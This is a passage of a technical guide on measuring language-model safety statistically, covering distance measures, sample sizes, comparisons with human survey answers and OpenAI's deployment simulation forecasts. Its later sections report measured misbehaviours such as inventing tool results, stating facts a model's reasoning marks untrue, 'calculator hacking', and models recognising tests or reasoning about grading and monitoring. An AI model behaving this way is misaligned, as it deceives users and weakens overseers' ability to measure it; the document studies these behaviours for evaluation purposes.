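The noise floor of the ordinary Wasserstein distance falls very slowly with sample size when embeddings have many dimensions. Suppose a model's embeddings are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A smaller ball of radius r around one text covers at most a share rᵈ of that distribution, so the probability that a new text lies within r of at least one of n earlier texts is at most n rᵈ. This bound is one half when r = (2n)^(−1/d). So even when two samples come from the same model, on average at least half of the texts in the second have to move at least that far to reach a text in the first. With 5,000 texts in 50 dimensions, r is 0.83.

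The noise floor in this example cannot fall faster than n^(−1/d). If d is above 2 and the costs are ordinary distances, a standard theorem gives an upper bound that falls at the same rate for any distribution within a bounded region. Embeddings from GPT-2 Large have 1,280 dimensions, but real texts probably occupy far fewer, so the noise floor should fall faster in practice than d = 1,280 would imply.

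The MMD does not slow down in this way. The Gaussian kernel, for example, takes values between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for identical texts. With any such kernel, the squared MMD between two independent samples of n texts each from the same source averages at most 2/n, if each text's comparison with itself is included. The average MMD is therefore at most √(2/n), or 0.02 for samples of 5,000 texts, in any number of dimensions.

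For the double-sliced distance behind SOL, *SOL* proves that the expected error from sampling n texts on each side is at most

√8 · R · √m / n^(1/4),

where m is the average squared size of the random weight curves. The theorem requires that all token states lie within a ball of radius R and that the texts are independent of each other and of the random slices. A second term covers the finite number of slices and requires the curves to have a finite fourth moment. The number of dimensions does not affect the rate, although it can affect R, and SOL multiplies the final distance by √d. In practice, the choice of texts caused more variation than the choice of slices up to about 5,000 texts, so extra slices cannot make up for a small sample.

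Here is the effect of using 100 times as many texts:

| Distance | Rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, 50 dimensions | n^(−1/50) | 9% |
| Wasserstein, 10 dimensions | n^(−1/10) | 37% |
| Double-sliced Wasserstein (upper bound) | n^(−1/4) | 68% |
| MMD | n^(−1/2) | 90% |

A test with a low noise floor can still have little power, because the real difference may be tiny on the same scale. The bound of √(2/n) also holds for a kernel that counts only exact matches between whole answers. But in tests by Gao and colleagues with 250 answers from each source, that kernel lost power rapidly as the maximum answer length rose from 1 to 50 tokens. The kernel that compares tokens position by position kept its power best.

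### Sample sizes for the running example

To compare two rates p₁ and p₂ with equal numbers of independent answers, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each model. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a calculation of this kind.

| Difference to detect | Rates | Answers per model |
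|---|---|---|
| Model A's drop in refusals | 70% and 40% | 40 |
| Model B's rise in harmful answers | 0.5% and 1.5% | 1,550 |
| The same threefold rise at a tenth of the rates | 0.05% and 0.15% | 15,700 |

Testing model B requires about 39 times as many answers as testing model A. Even with 1,550 answers from each model, the tester should expect only about 8 harmful ones from the reference model and 23 from model B. The formula is rough for such small counts, and a standard correction raises the requirement to about 1,750. An imperfect judge also raises the requirement. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the uncorrected formula gives about 3,700 answers from each model.

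The number of samples needed also depends on the choice of distance. A test based on the MMD with the category kernel also detects model A with about 40 answers, but it needs roughly 20,000 from each model to detect model B. Most of the test's noise comes from chance changes in the refusal rate, and model B's extra harmful answers add very little to the distance. When harm is rare, comparing harm rates directly requires far fewer answers.

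A typical pass/fail test is far too small for this purpose. With one answer to each of 200 prompts, the harm rate would have to rise from 0.5% to about 5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### More prompts or more answers per prompt

The 1,550 answers in the running example all respond to one prompt, so they provide no information about other prompts. To draw conclusions about a whole category of requests, a tester has to treat the prompts as a sample too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. With N independent prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

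[Var(x) + E(σ²) / K] / N,

where x is a prompt's true average score and σ² is the variance of single answers to that prompt. More answers per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both.

The two models in a comparison should answer the same prompts. A prompt that is risky for one model is often risky for the other, and this shared variation cancels when the tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the average difference, the same reduction the tester would get by doubling the number of prompts.

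For example, suppose that 5% of prompts are risky. On those prompts the reference model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and model B 30% of the time, and neither does so on other prompts. The overall rates are again 0.5% and 1.5%. For 80% power, the tester needs approximately:

| Answers per prompt | Prompts per model, different sets | Prompts, same set | Answers per model, same set |
|---|---|---|---|
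| 1 | 1,550 | 1,330 | 1,330 |
| 10 | 490 | 270 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 380 | 160 | 16,000 |

If good prompts are hard to write, ten answers to each of 270 prompts may be the best choice. If prompts are plentiful, collecting one answer per prompt requires the fewest answers in total. Going from 10 to 100 answers per prompt saves few prompts, and a set of 160 would contain only about eight risky ones, too few for the formula to be reliable.

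Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise, as Miller shows with prompts whose failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each prompt always passes or always fails. The variation between prompts is then as large as the total variation of single sampled answers was at the original temperature, and sampling more answers per prompt can no longer reduce it.

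### Paraphrases and other related prompts

Six paraphrases of one question provide less information than six separate questions, because a model that fails on one version will often fail on the others. The ordinary standard error treats all six as independent and comes out too small. A clustered standard error corrects this by adding the products of deviations within each group of related prompts:

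SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts in the same group. If related prompts tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For a paired comparison, the scores sᵢ are the differences between the two models on each prompt.

The correction can be large. Miller computed standard errors with and without it for Anthropic models on three capability tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates each math problem into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On the reading test RACE-H, it hardly changed.

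Kaplan's study of drift in model behavior treats six paraphrases as one unit, and cites an analysis that found typical standard errors to be 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a supposed 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time. Standard errors also come out too small if a tester counts repeated answers to one prompt as independent prompts.

A mixed-effects model is another way to handle related prompts. It gives each group of prompts its own random shift and uses a single number to describe how large these shifts usually are. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that this number is only an average if some groups are more repetitive than others, whereas Miller's formula uses the pattern in the data directly.

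These formulas work for averages such as harm rates. For more complicated measures a tester can use the bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data:

1. Draw prompts at random from the prompt set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. If the prompts come in groups of paraphrases, draw whole groups.
2. Keep all of both models' answers to each drawn prompt, and recompute the difference of interest.
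3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% interval.

The bootstrap is a poor way to test whether a distance is zero. Each resample contains duplicates, so it acts like a smaller sample, which raises the noise floor. A permutation test that shuffles answers between the models within each prompt avoids this problem.

### What to report

A report on model B might state that its harm rate was 1.0 percentage point higher than the reference model's, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7, based on one answer from each model to each of 1,550 prompts. Readers also need the following to judge a comparison:

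- the number of prompts, answers per prompt and groups of related prompts
- the sampling settings, the judge and, where relevant, the embedding and the number of clusters
- the noise floor at the same sample size, with its spread across repetitions
- each model's result with its standard error, and the paired difference with an interval that accounts for related prompts
- the smallest difference that the test had an 80% chance of detecting, especially if it found none
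- the number of comparisons and any correction for it, since comparing ten equally safe models in pairs at the 5% level gives about two false alarms among 45 tests

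## Human answers as the reference distribution

MAUVE compares a model's writing with human writing in general. Surveys allow a narrower comparison, because many people have answered the same question by choosing from the same options. A tester can ask a model that question and compare the two distributions of answers. The result depends on which people took part and what the survey asked. Whether a model should reproduce people's disagreements is also debatable. A researcher simulating a survey needs answers that vary as people's do, but someone asking for the safe dose of a painkiller needs one good answer.

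### From survey answers to a distance

The standard method comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, who built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, health and privacy. For each question the method has three steps:

1. Compute the share of people who chose each option, with weights that correct for groups the poll reached too often or too rarely. The reference distribution can be all respondents or one of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.
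2. List the options for the model as A, B, C and so on, read off the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account, and divide it by its largest possible value. Subtracting the result from 1 and averaging over all questions gives a score between 0 and 1.

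The second step leaves out the option to refuse. A model that refused 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% as people do would get a perfect score, so Santurkar and colleagues compare refusal rates separately.

Many services no longer return token probabilities, but a tester can sample answers instead. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) prompts models in two ways, asking for either a single answer as a person with a given profile or a probability for each option. The two methods can give different results. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites a benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models' stated percentages were closer to human shares than their sampled answers were. A model may correctly state that 40% of people oppose a policy and still support the policy in every sampled answer. Safety testers should use the sampled answers, since those are what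 users receive.

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now outdated. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the US public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Models trained on human feedback were further from the public than models without that training. One of them, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought its answers modestly closer to that group's.

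A model can score high without having learned what people think. If people's answers to a question with four ordered options split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a model that picks an option at random scores 0.83, while one that always gives the most common answer scores 0.67. This may partly explain why ada, a small model without feedback training, scored 0.822 when compared with political moderates, while text-davinci-003 scored only 0.705.

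### Training a model to match people

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to reproduce the human shares in OpinionQA. On questions held back from training, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. Adjusting the temperature alone, with one value for all questions, lowered the distance to 0.17. A separate temperature for each question gave 0.11, but choosing those temperatures requires already knowing the human answers.

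Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time, using Pew surveys on eight topics. Training on almost any topic improved the match on the others, and the gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. Some of this transfer may have come from the model learning to spread its answers more widely, rather than from learning about opinions, since changing the temperature alone produced more than half of the overall improvement.

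The training had side effects that the distance did not measure. The model trained on OpinionQA gave fewer correct answers on a general-knowledge test. A second version, trained on open-ended answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on that test but left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. Jo did not measure safety, and larger models may react differently. Still, a developer who trains a model to answer more like people would need to rerun the safety tests afterwards.

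### Similar averages, different spread

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions with 11 models in place of the human participants. In one experiment, participants decide how much stock to order before they know the demand. The models received nearly the same instructions as people and gave the same number of answers. The paper checked whether the models reproduced the published effects and how far their answers were from the human distribution.

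The largest Qwen model reproduced the effects in seven of the nine experiments, but every model's distributions differed substantially from people's. For the largest Llama model, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance from the human distribution in four experiments. In the stock-ordering task, people's orders varied widely, while even the strong models mostly ordered one of a few amounts. In two other experiments, the error in the average contributed more than the difference in spread.

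*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* is a similar case with a single question, which asks how important God is in a person's life on a scale from 1 to 10. Three models answered it 100 times as each of 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. Gemma 3 answered 7 almost every time, which is close to the US average of 6.7 and the Slovak average of 6.4. But 39% of Americans answered 10 and another large group answered 1, so the normalized Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the human answers was 0.29 for Americans. For Slovaks it was 0.31.

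The paper describes the same pattern for Chinese profiles, but this is inconsistent with its reported numbers. The Chinese average is 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would be at least about 0.47 away, while the reported distance is 0.20.

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, compared models with 52 people in South Korea who had stated how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under 12 different promotions. The table includes two simple predictions that use only the human data:

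| Prediction | Average error in the mean | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys the human average for that promotion | 0 | 2.67 |
| All human answers, pooled across promotions | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the model with the best averages | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the closest distribution | 1.43 | 1.47 |

The first prediction gets the averages exactly right, yet it is about four times as far from people's answers as the second, which ignores the promotions. The pooled answers have an advantage because they come from the same 52 people and the promotions changed purchases only slightly. Models did better at predicting which brand people would choose. The best model had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014 from people's answers, compared with 0.074 for the pooled answers.

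In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, by contrast, the averages are far apart. The researchers compared 106 models with about 95,000 people on ten values, such as security and achievement. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Differences in the averages made up about 92% of the squared distance. The spread of the models' answers was also often too narrow, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country did.

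Training models to be assistants is one possible cause of the narrow spread. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), instruction-tuned models varied less than people across repeated answers. Base models, which lack that training, gave many more invalid answers, so they are not an easy substitute. But *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) also found a narrowed spread in conventional statistical predictors. A predictor with little information about a person makes the smallest errors by guessing close to the average. The same study compared models with versions whose safety training had been removed. Safety training seemed to help gpt-oss with sensitive political questions, but it may have distorted Gemma 3's predictions.

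The narrowing can be an advantage if the aim is to predict individuals' answers. If 60% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always says yes agrees with 60% of people. A model that says yes at random 60% of the time matches the distribution exactly but agrees with only 52% of people on average. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that prompt changes that improve agreement with individuals can worsen the match between the model's distribution and the human one.

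### Deciding whether a distance is large

One yardstick is the distance between two random halves of the human sample. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used it for two psychological questionnaires that 85 people had completed. The comparison covers 251 set-ups, each a different combination of model, settings and prompt:

| Questionnaire | Distance between human halves | Average distance between people and models | Middle 95% of set-ups |
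|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Gut feelings about Black and white Americans | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

The average set-up was clearly further from people than the two halves of the human sample were from each other, but some set-ups were just as close. Each half contains only about 42 people, so the distance between halves includes more chance variation than a comparison with all 85 people would. A model's distance from people can therefore be smaller than the distance between halves even when the model does differ from people.

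Two halves of one sample also share the same recruitment and laboratory. Zhang and colleagues instead used the average distance between separate human datasets, mostly from different sites. This is a better baseline for judging whether a model could pass for another group of participants.

Split halves can also show how much of a poor result is due to noise in the human data. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) ranks questions by how much people's answers vary. The rankings from two human halves had a correlation of 0.92, so noise cannot explain why the ranking from a model not trained on the survey had a correlation of only 0.30 with a half. For rankings by the difference between ideological groups, however, the human halves had a correlation of only 0.35, and one fine-tuned model reached 0.47. A model can score higher than a human half because each half is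 a noisy estimate. Even a perfect prediction would have a correlation of only about √0.35, or 0.59, with a half.

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, argue that any cut-off for a distance is arbitrary and propose a permutation test instead. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 498 especially contentious OpinionQA questions as a member of various groups, such as those defined by race, age or income. For every group, the test found a significant difference on at least 75% of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

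This is strong evidence that the distributions differ, but as with any test of exact equality, the tester still has to choose a cut-off for how large a difference matters. If opinion is evenly divided, 1,000 answers from each distribution give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points, and 10,000 give the same chance of detecting about 2 points.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models seemed to match human answers to a security survey well when scored as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most matched poorly on a score based on the chi-squared statistic. The first score is easy to misread because the divergence is often small. Model A in the running example refuses 40% of the time instead of 70%, yet would still score about 0.95 against the reference model.

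### How much depends on the analyst's choices

Cummins varied four choices that researchers make when they simulate people: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and the number of questions per prompt. One outcome, the correlation between the two questionnaires, was 0.26 among the human participants but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the set-ups. One set-up with GPT-3.5 gave correlations of 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

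Part of the apparent error comes from the small human sample. When that sample was split in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the typical difference of 0.26 between a set-up's correlation and that of a half. But every set-up was compared with the same human data, so noise in that data cannot explain why the set-ups disagreed so strongly with each other.

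The problem also affects published results. Cummins reanalyzed a well-known study by Argyle and colleagues, using 500 respondents from a US election survey. The original study had measured how well a model reproduced the relationships among 11 survey items, such as age, ideology and vote. The pattern in its simulated data correlated with the human pattern at 0.72. In the reanalysis, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across 53 usable set-ups.

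No set-up was reliably the best. A close match to the distribution on one questionnaire did not predict a close match on the other. When Cummins chose the best set-up using half of the 85 participants, its error in the correlation was 0.003 on that half and 0.381 on the other. The same procedure worked much better with the 500 survey respondents. A developer who tries many set-ups and reports the most human-like one may therefore be reporting a chance match. Cummins recommends choosing the criterion in advance, showing the results of all reasonable set-ups and confirming the chosen one on new human data. For a safety test, the settings and prompts that users encounter are the natural choice.

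### From "closer to people" to "safer"

Even a precise and honestly reported distance from people is not yet a safety result. The argument that a model is safer because it answers more like people needs four premises:

1. The right people answered the right questions.
2. Their answers are acceptable, including the rare ones.
3. A smaller distance means less harm.
4. Behavior that is acceptable when spread over many people is also acceptable in one model that answers all of them.

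The first premise is difficult because people do not share a single distribution of answers that could serve as the reference. As Santurkar and colleagues point out, no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, the Polish model Bielik initially matched certain groups of Americans worst. After training on those groups' most common answers, it matched them better, but it then matched elderly Chinese people worst.

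If the running example's reference distribution came from people, the example would contradict the third premise, because model B is more harmful than model A but much closer to that distribution.

Three invented cases test the argument further. In each of them, a model that copied people exactly would have a distance of zero:

| Request | People's answers | A better model | Its total variation from people |
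|---|---|---|---|
| Help me forge a prescription | 98% refuse, 2% help | Always refuses | 0.02 |
| Is assisted dying ever right? | 50% yes, 50% no | Explains the main arguments on both sides | 1 |
| Do antibiotics cure a cold? | 60% no, 40% yes | Always says no | 0.40 |

The forgery request violates the second and fourth premises, and the model that always refuses it is safer because it differs from people. Someone seeking a forged prescription would have to approach about 50 people on average to find one willing to help, and any of them might call the police. With a model that copies people, the same person could repeat the request 100 times in private, with an 87% chance of getting help at least once.

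On assisted dying, a model that copied the survey answers would tell half of its users yes and the other half no. Each user would see only one answer, so the balance across users would not help any of them. A model that always said yes would have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the survey answers. A model that explained both sides would be at the maximum distance of 1, because the survey offered no such option, so it would count as less like people than the model that always said yes. Not everyone will agree that a balanced answer is best here, but that is an ethical question that measuring distance from survey answers cannot settle.

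In the antibiotics case, the copy would mislead 40% of the people who ask. A tester could sensibly use doctors' answers as the reference distribution instead of the general public's, but the safety would then come from the doctors' knowledge. A model that matched doctors perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

A demand-forecasting experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a real example of this ambiguity. The researchers measured how strongly participants reacted to their previous error. The ideal value is 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People averaged 0.59 and 0.89, while GPT-4 averaged 0.16 and 0.33. GPT-4 was therefore closer to the ideal than people were in the stable market, but much further from it in the unstable one. A tester who knew only how far GPT-4 was from people could not have told which difference was an improvement.

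### Human answers as a warning sign

The best reply to these objections is that human answers can be useful without being a target. They show which answers people give that a model does not. If a model's answers give any president an approval rating above 99%, that is a sign of one-sidedness, whatever the right figure may be. Santurkar and colleagues recommend using their dataset to find such problems, not as a benchmark to optimize. They also found that every model they tested represented some groups poorly, including widowed people and those over 65. A developer could investigate this without trying to match the whole US population.

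This reply is convincing for questions on which reasonable people disagree. If a model has lost most of the variety in human answers to such questions, that matters because millions of users may all receive the same view. For the forgery request, however, a developer wants a lack of variety.

Suppose 30% of people would advise someone to talk to a careless colleague before reporting them, and a model never gives this advice. The forward KL from people to the model would be very large or infinite, which shows that the model is missing an answer that is common among people. A tester can then read the missing answers and decide whether users would be better off if the model sometimes gave them.

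## Curated test prompts compared with real conversations

A failure rate describes a prompt distribution as much as it describes a model. If prompt x makes up a share w(x) of all requests, and the model answers it harmfully with probability p(x), the failure rate is

Σ w(x) p(x).

A tester can change this number without touching the model, simply by picking different prompts. In this invented example, one request in 1,000 is provocative and the test contains only provocative requests:

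| | Failures on ordinary requests | Failures on provocative requests (the test) | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 0.01% | 20% | 0.03% |
| Model K | 0.1% | 5% | 0.10% |

Model J fails four times as often as model K on the test but less than a third as often in use.

OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are ChatGPT conversations that the company selected because earlier models had handled them badly. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed graphic violence in 16.9% of the violence tests and disallowed sexual content in 6.7% of the sexual-content tests. In actual ChatGPT conversations, disallowed sexual content was more common than disallowed graphic violence, at 0.110% compared with 0.014%. The test rate was about 1,200 times the real rate for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor would give the real rates from the test rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System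 Card* (2026), the safety document released with GPT-5.6, warns that error rates on these prompts are "not representative of average production traffic."

Selecting prompts by past failures can also distort comparisons between an old model and a new one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on any given prompt, and testers run 1,000 prompts once each and keep the 100 or so on which it failed. A new model with identical behavior would fail on about ten of those, so it would seem to have fixed 90% of the problem. Running the old model again on the selected prompts removes this error, but the old model is still at a disadvantage because the prompts target its weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this disadvantage for a set of jailbreaks designed to defeat earlier models, which refused less often than Astra did.

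### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method for estimating failure rates in use before a model is released. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
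3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each, and record the share of answers it flags. These shares are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

This is still a pass/fail test with one answer per prompt, but the prompts occur about as often in the test as they did in real use. The test leaves out how users would react to the new model, because it covers only one answer per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

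The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 behaviors, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. The data came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

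The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model came out, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20. Both sets were blind, because nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21, but only the first was made before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

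The simplest task was to predict whether a behavior would become more or less common with a new model. The comparison with challenging prompts covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. Three of the six misses with the challenging prompts were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test gave no prediction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

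Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. However, a forecast can be that accurate and still be no better than assuming that nothing will change. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
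|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in false claims about tools, which the old rate could not have shown. But it did worse than the old rate on the last three rows. Overall, it came closer than the old rate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and its average score, which measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts, was no better (p = 0.66).

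Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed at least 1.5-fold. Looking only at these behaviors favors the simulation, because using the old rate amounts to forecasting no change, which must be off by at least 1.5-fold for each of them. Developers also don't know before release which behaviors will change. Still, they most need to know about large changes, and a forecast of no change can't predict any.

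The simulation did better than rates estimated from the challenging prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the team corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The corrections reduced the simulation's lead. The forecasts made before the release were not significantly better than either alternative.

The worst forecast, for calculator hacking in a model released after GPT-5.1, was 21 times too low. In this behavior, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that the same method, with an automatic search of the simulated answers, would have discovered it before that release.

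### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real service or because people send the new model different prompts. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own real conversations. The full error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay) × (replay / real rate),

where "replay" is the rate in those regenerated answers. Both sides of the first ratio use the same model and the same simulation, so it measures the shift in prompts. In the second ratio the prompts come from the same source, so it measures the environment, such as differences in software or in the results that tools return. The two errors can partly cancel.

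The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so it must account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator hacking forecast. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the simulation software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. If so, future forecasts should improve, but the researchers can't confirm this until new models are released.

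Prompt shift was smaller but harder to eliminate. The rates of many behaviors varied from week to week under a single model, and the typical variation was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

In later work, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 in its own conversations and found a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much by then that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so that release provided no new test of the method's accuracy.

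For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company compared two simulations, one with the new model and one with GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. The result differed from that of the challenging prompts:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Gore, challenging prompts | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| Sexual content, challenging prompts | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Sexual content, simulated use | 0.05% | 0.07% |

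The challenging prompts indicated a problem with gore. In the simulation, sexual content was the only category of disallowed content that increased significantly. Both results can be correct, since a model can get worse at handling difficult requests for gore that few users make. The increase in sexual content could also be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance level and did not correct for testing many categories.

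### Whether models recognize the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the measured failure rate too low. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test, searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and searched that reasoning for thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored.

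| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

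The first column shows that a model can easily recognize tests when asked, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. It does not show that the model noticed them unprompted. The other two columns come closer to measuring unprompted recognition, but they miss any awareness that the model does not write down.

The table also provides little evidence about curated prompts taken from real conversations, such as the challenging prompts, because the comparison did not include them. OpenAI says that many of its traditional tests come from real traffic and do not have this problem. Test recognition may therefore depend more on whether a prompt looks artificial than on whether someone selected it.

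Models showed slightly fewer signs of suspecting a test in simulated conversations than in real ones. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this to tool errors and other unexpected events, which tend to make models suspect a test. If a simulation has fewer of these events because its tools are unrealistic, the lower rate is a sign that it leaves out part of what happens in real conversations.

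### Telling simulated tool use from real use

Tools are the hardest part to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model generate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

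The realism check used a discriminator, a model based on GPT-5.4. It received the shared beginning of a session and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The discriminator mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them.

This is a two-sample test that uses the discriminator's choices instead of a distance such as the MMD. If real and simulated continuations came from the same distribution, any discriminator would be right half the time on average. An accuracy reliably above 50% is therefore evidence that the distributions differ.

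The accuracy also sets a minimum for the total variation t between them. Both continuations come from the part that the two distributions share with probability (1 − t)², and then the discriminator can only guess. Its accuracy a is therefore at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2, which means that

t ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − a)).

At an accuracy of 88.4%, as in the first version, t is at least 0.52. At 50.5%, t is at least 0.005, but it could be much higher, because a better discriminator might detect differences that this one missed. The researchers had also tuned the simulator's instructions against this discriminator over eight rounds, so the simulator may do less well against another. The real sessions came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so a good discriminator might have told the two models apart even if the simulated tools were perfect.

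Later simulations were easier to detect. As the discriminator, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated continuation as the real one 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The second figure is an accuracy of 57.4%, which would differ significantly from chance with about 180 pairs and implies a total variation distance of at least 0.08.

Even a perfect score would not prove that the simulation reproduces rare harm. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks and found serious misbehavior in 0.135% of them for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.063% for Astra. If a simulator were perfect except that Sol never seriously misbehaved in it, the best possible discriminator would be right at most 50.14% of the time.

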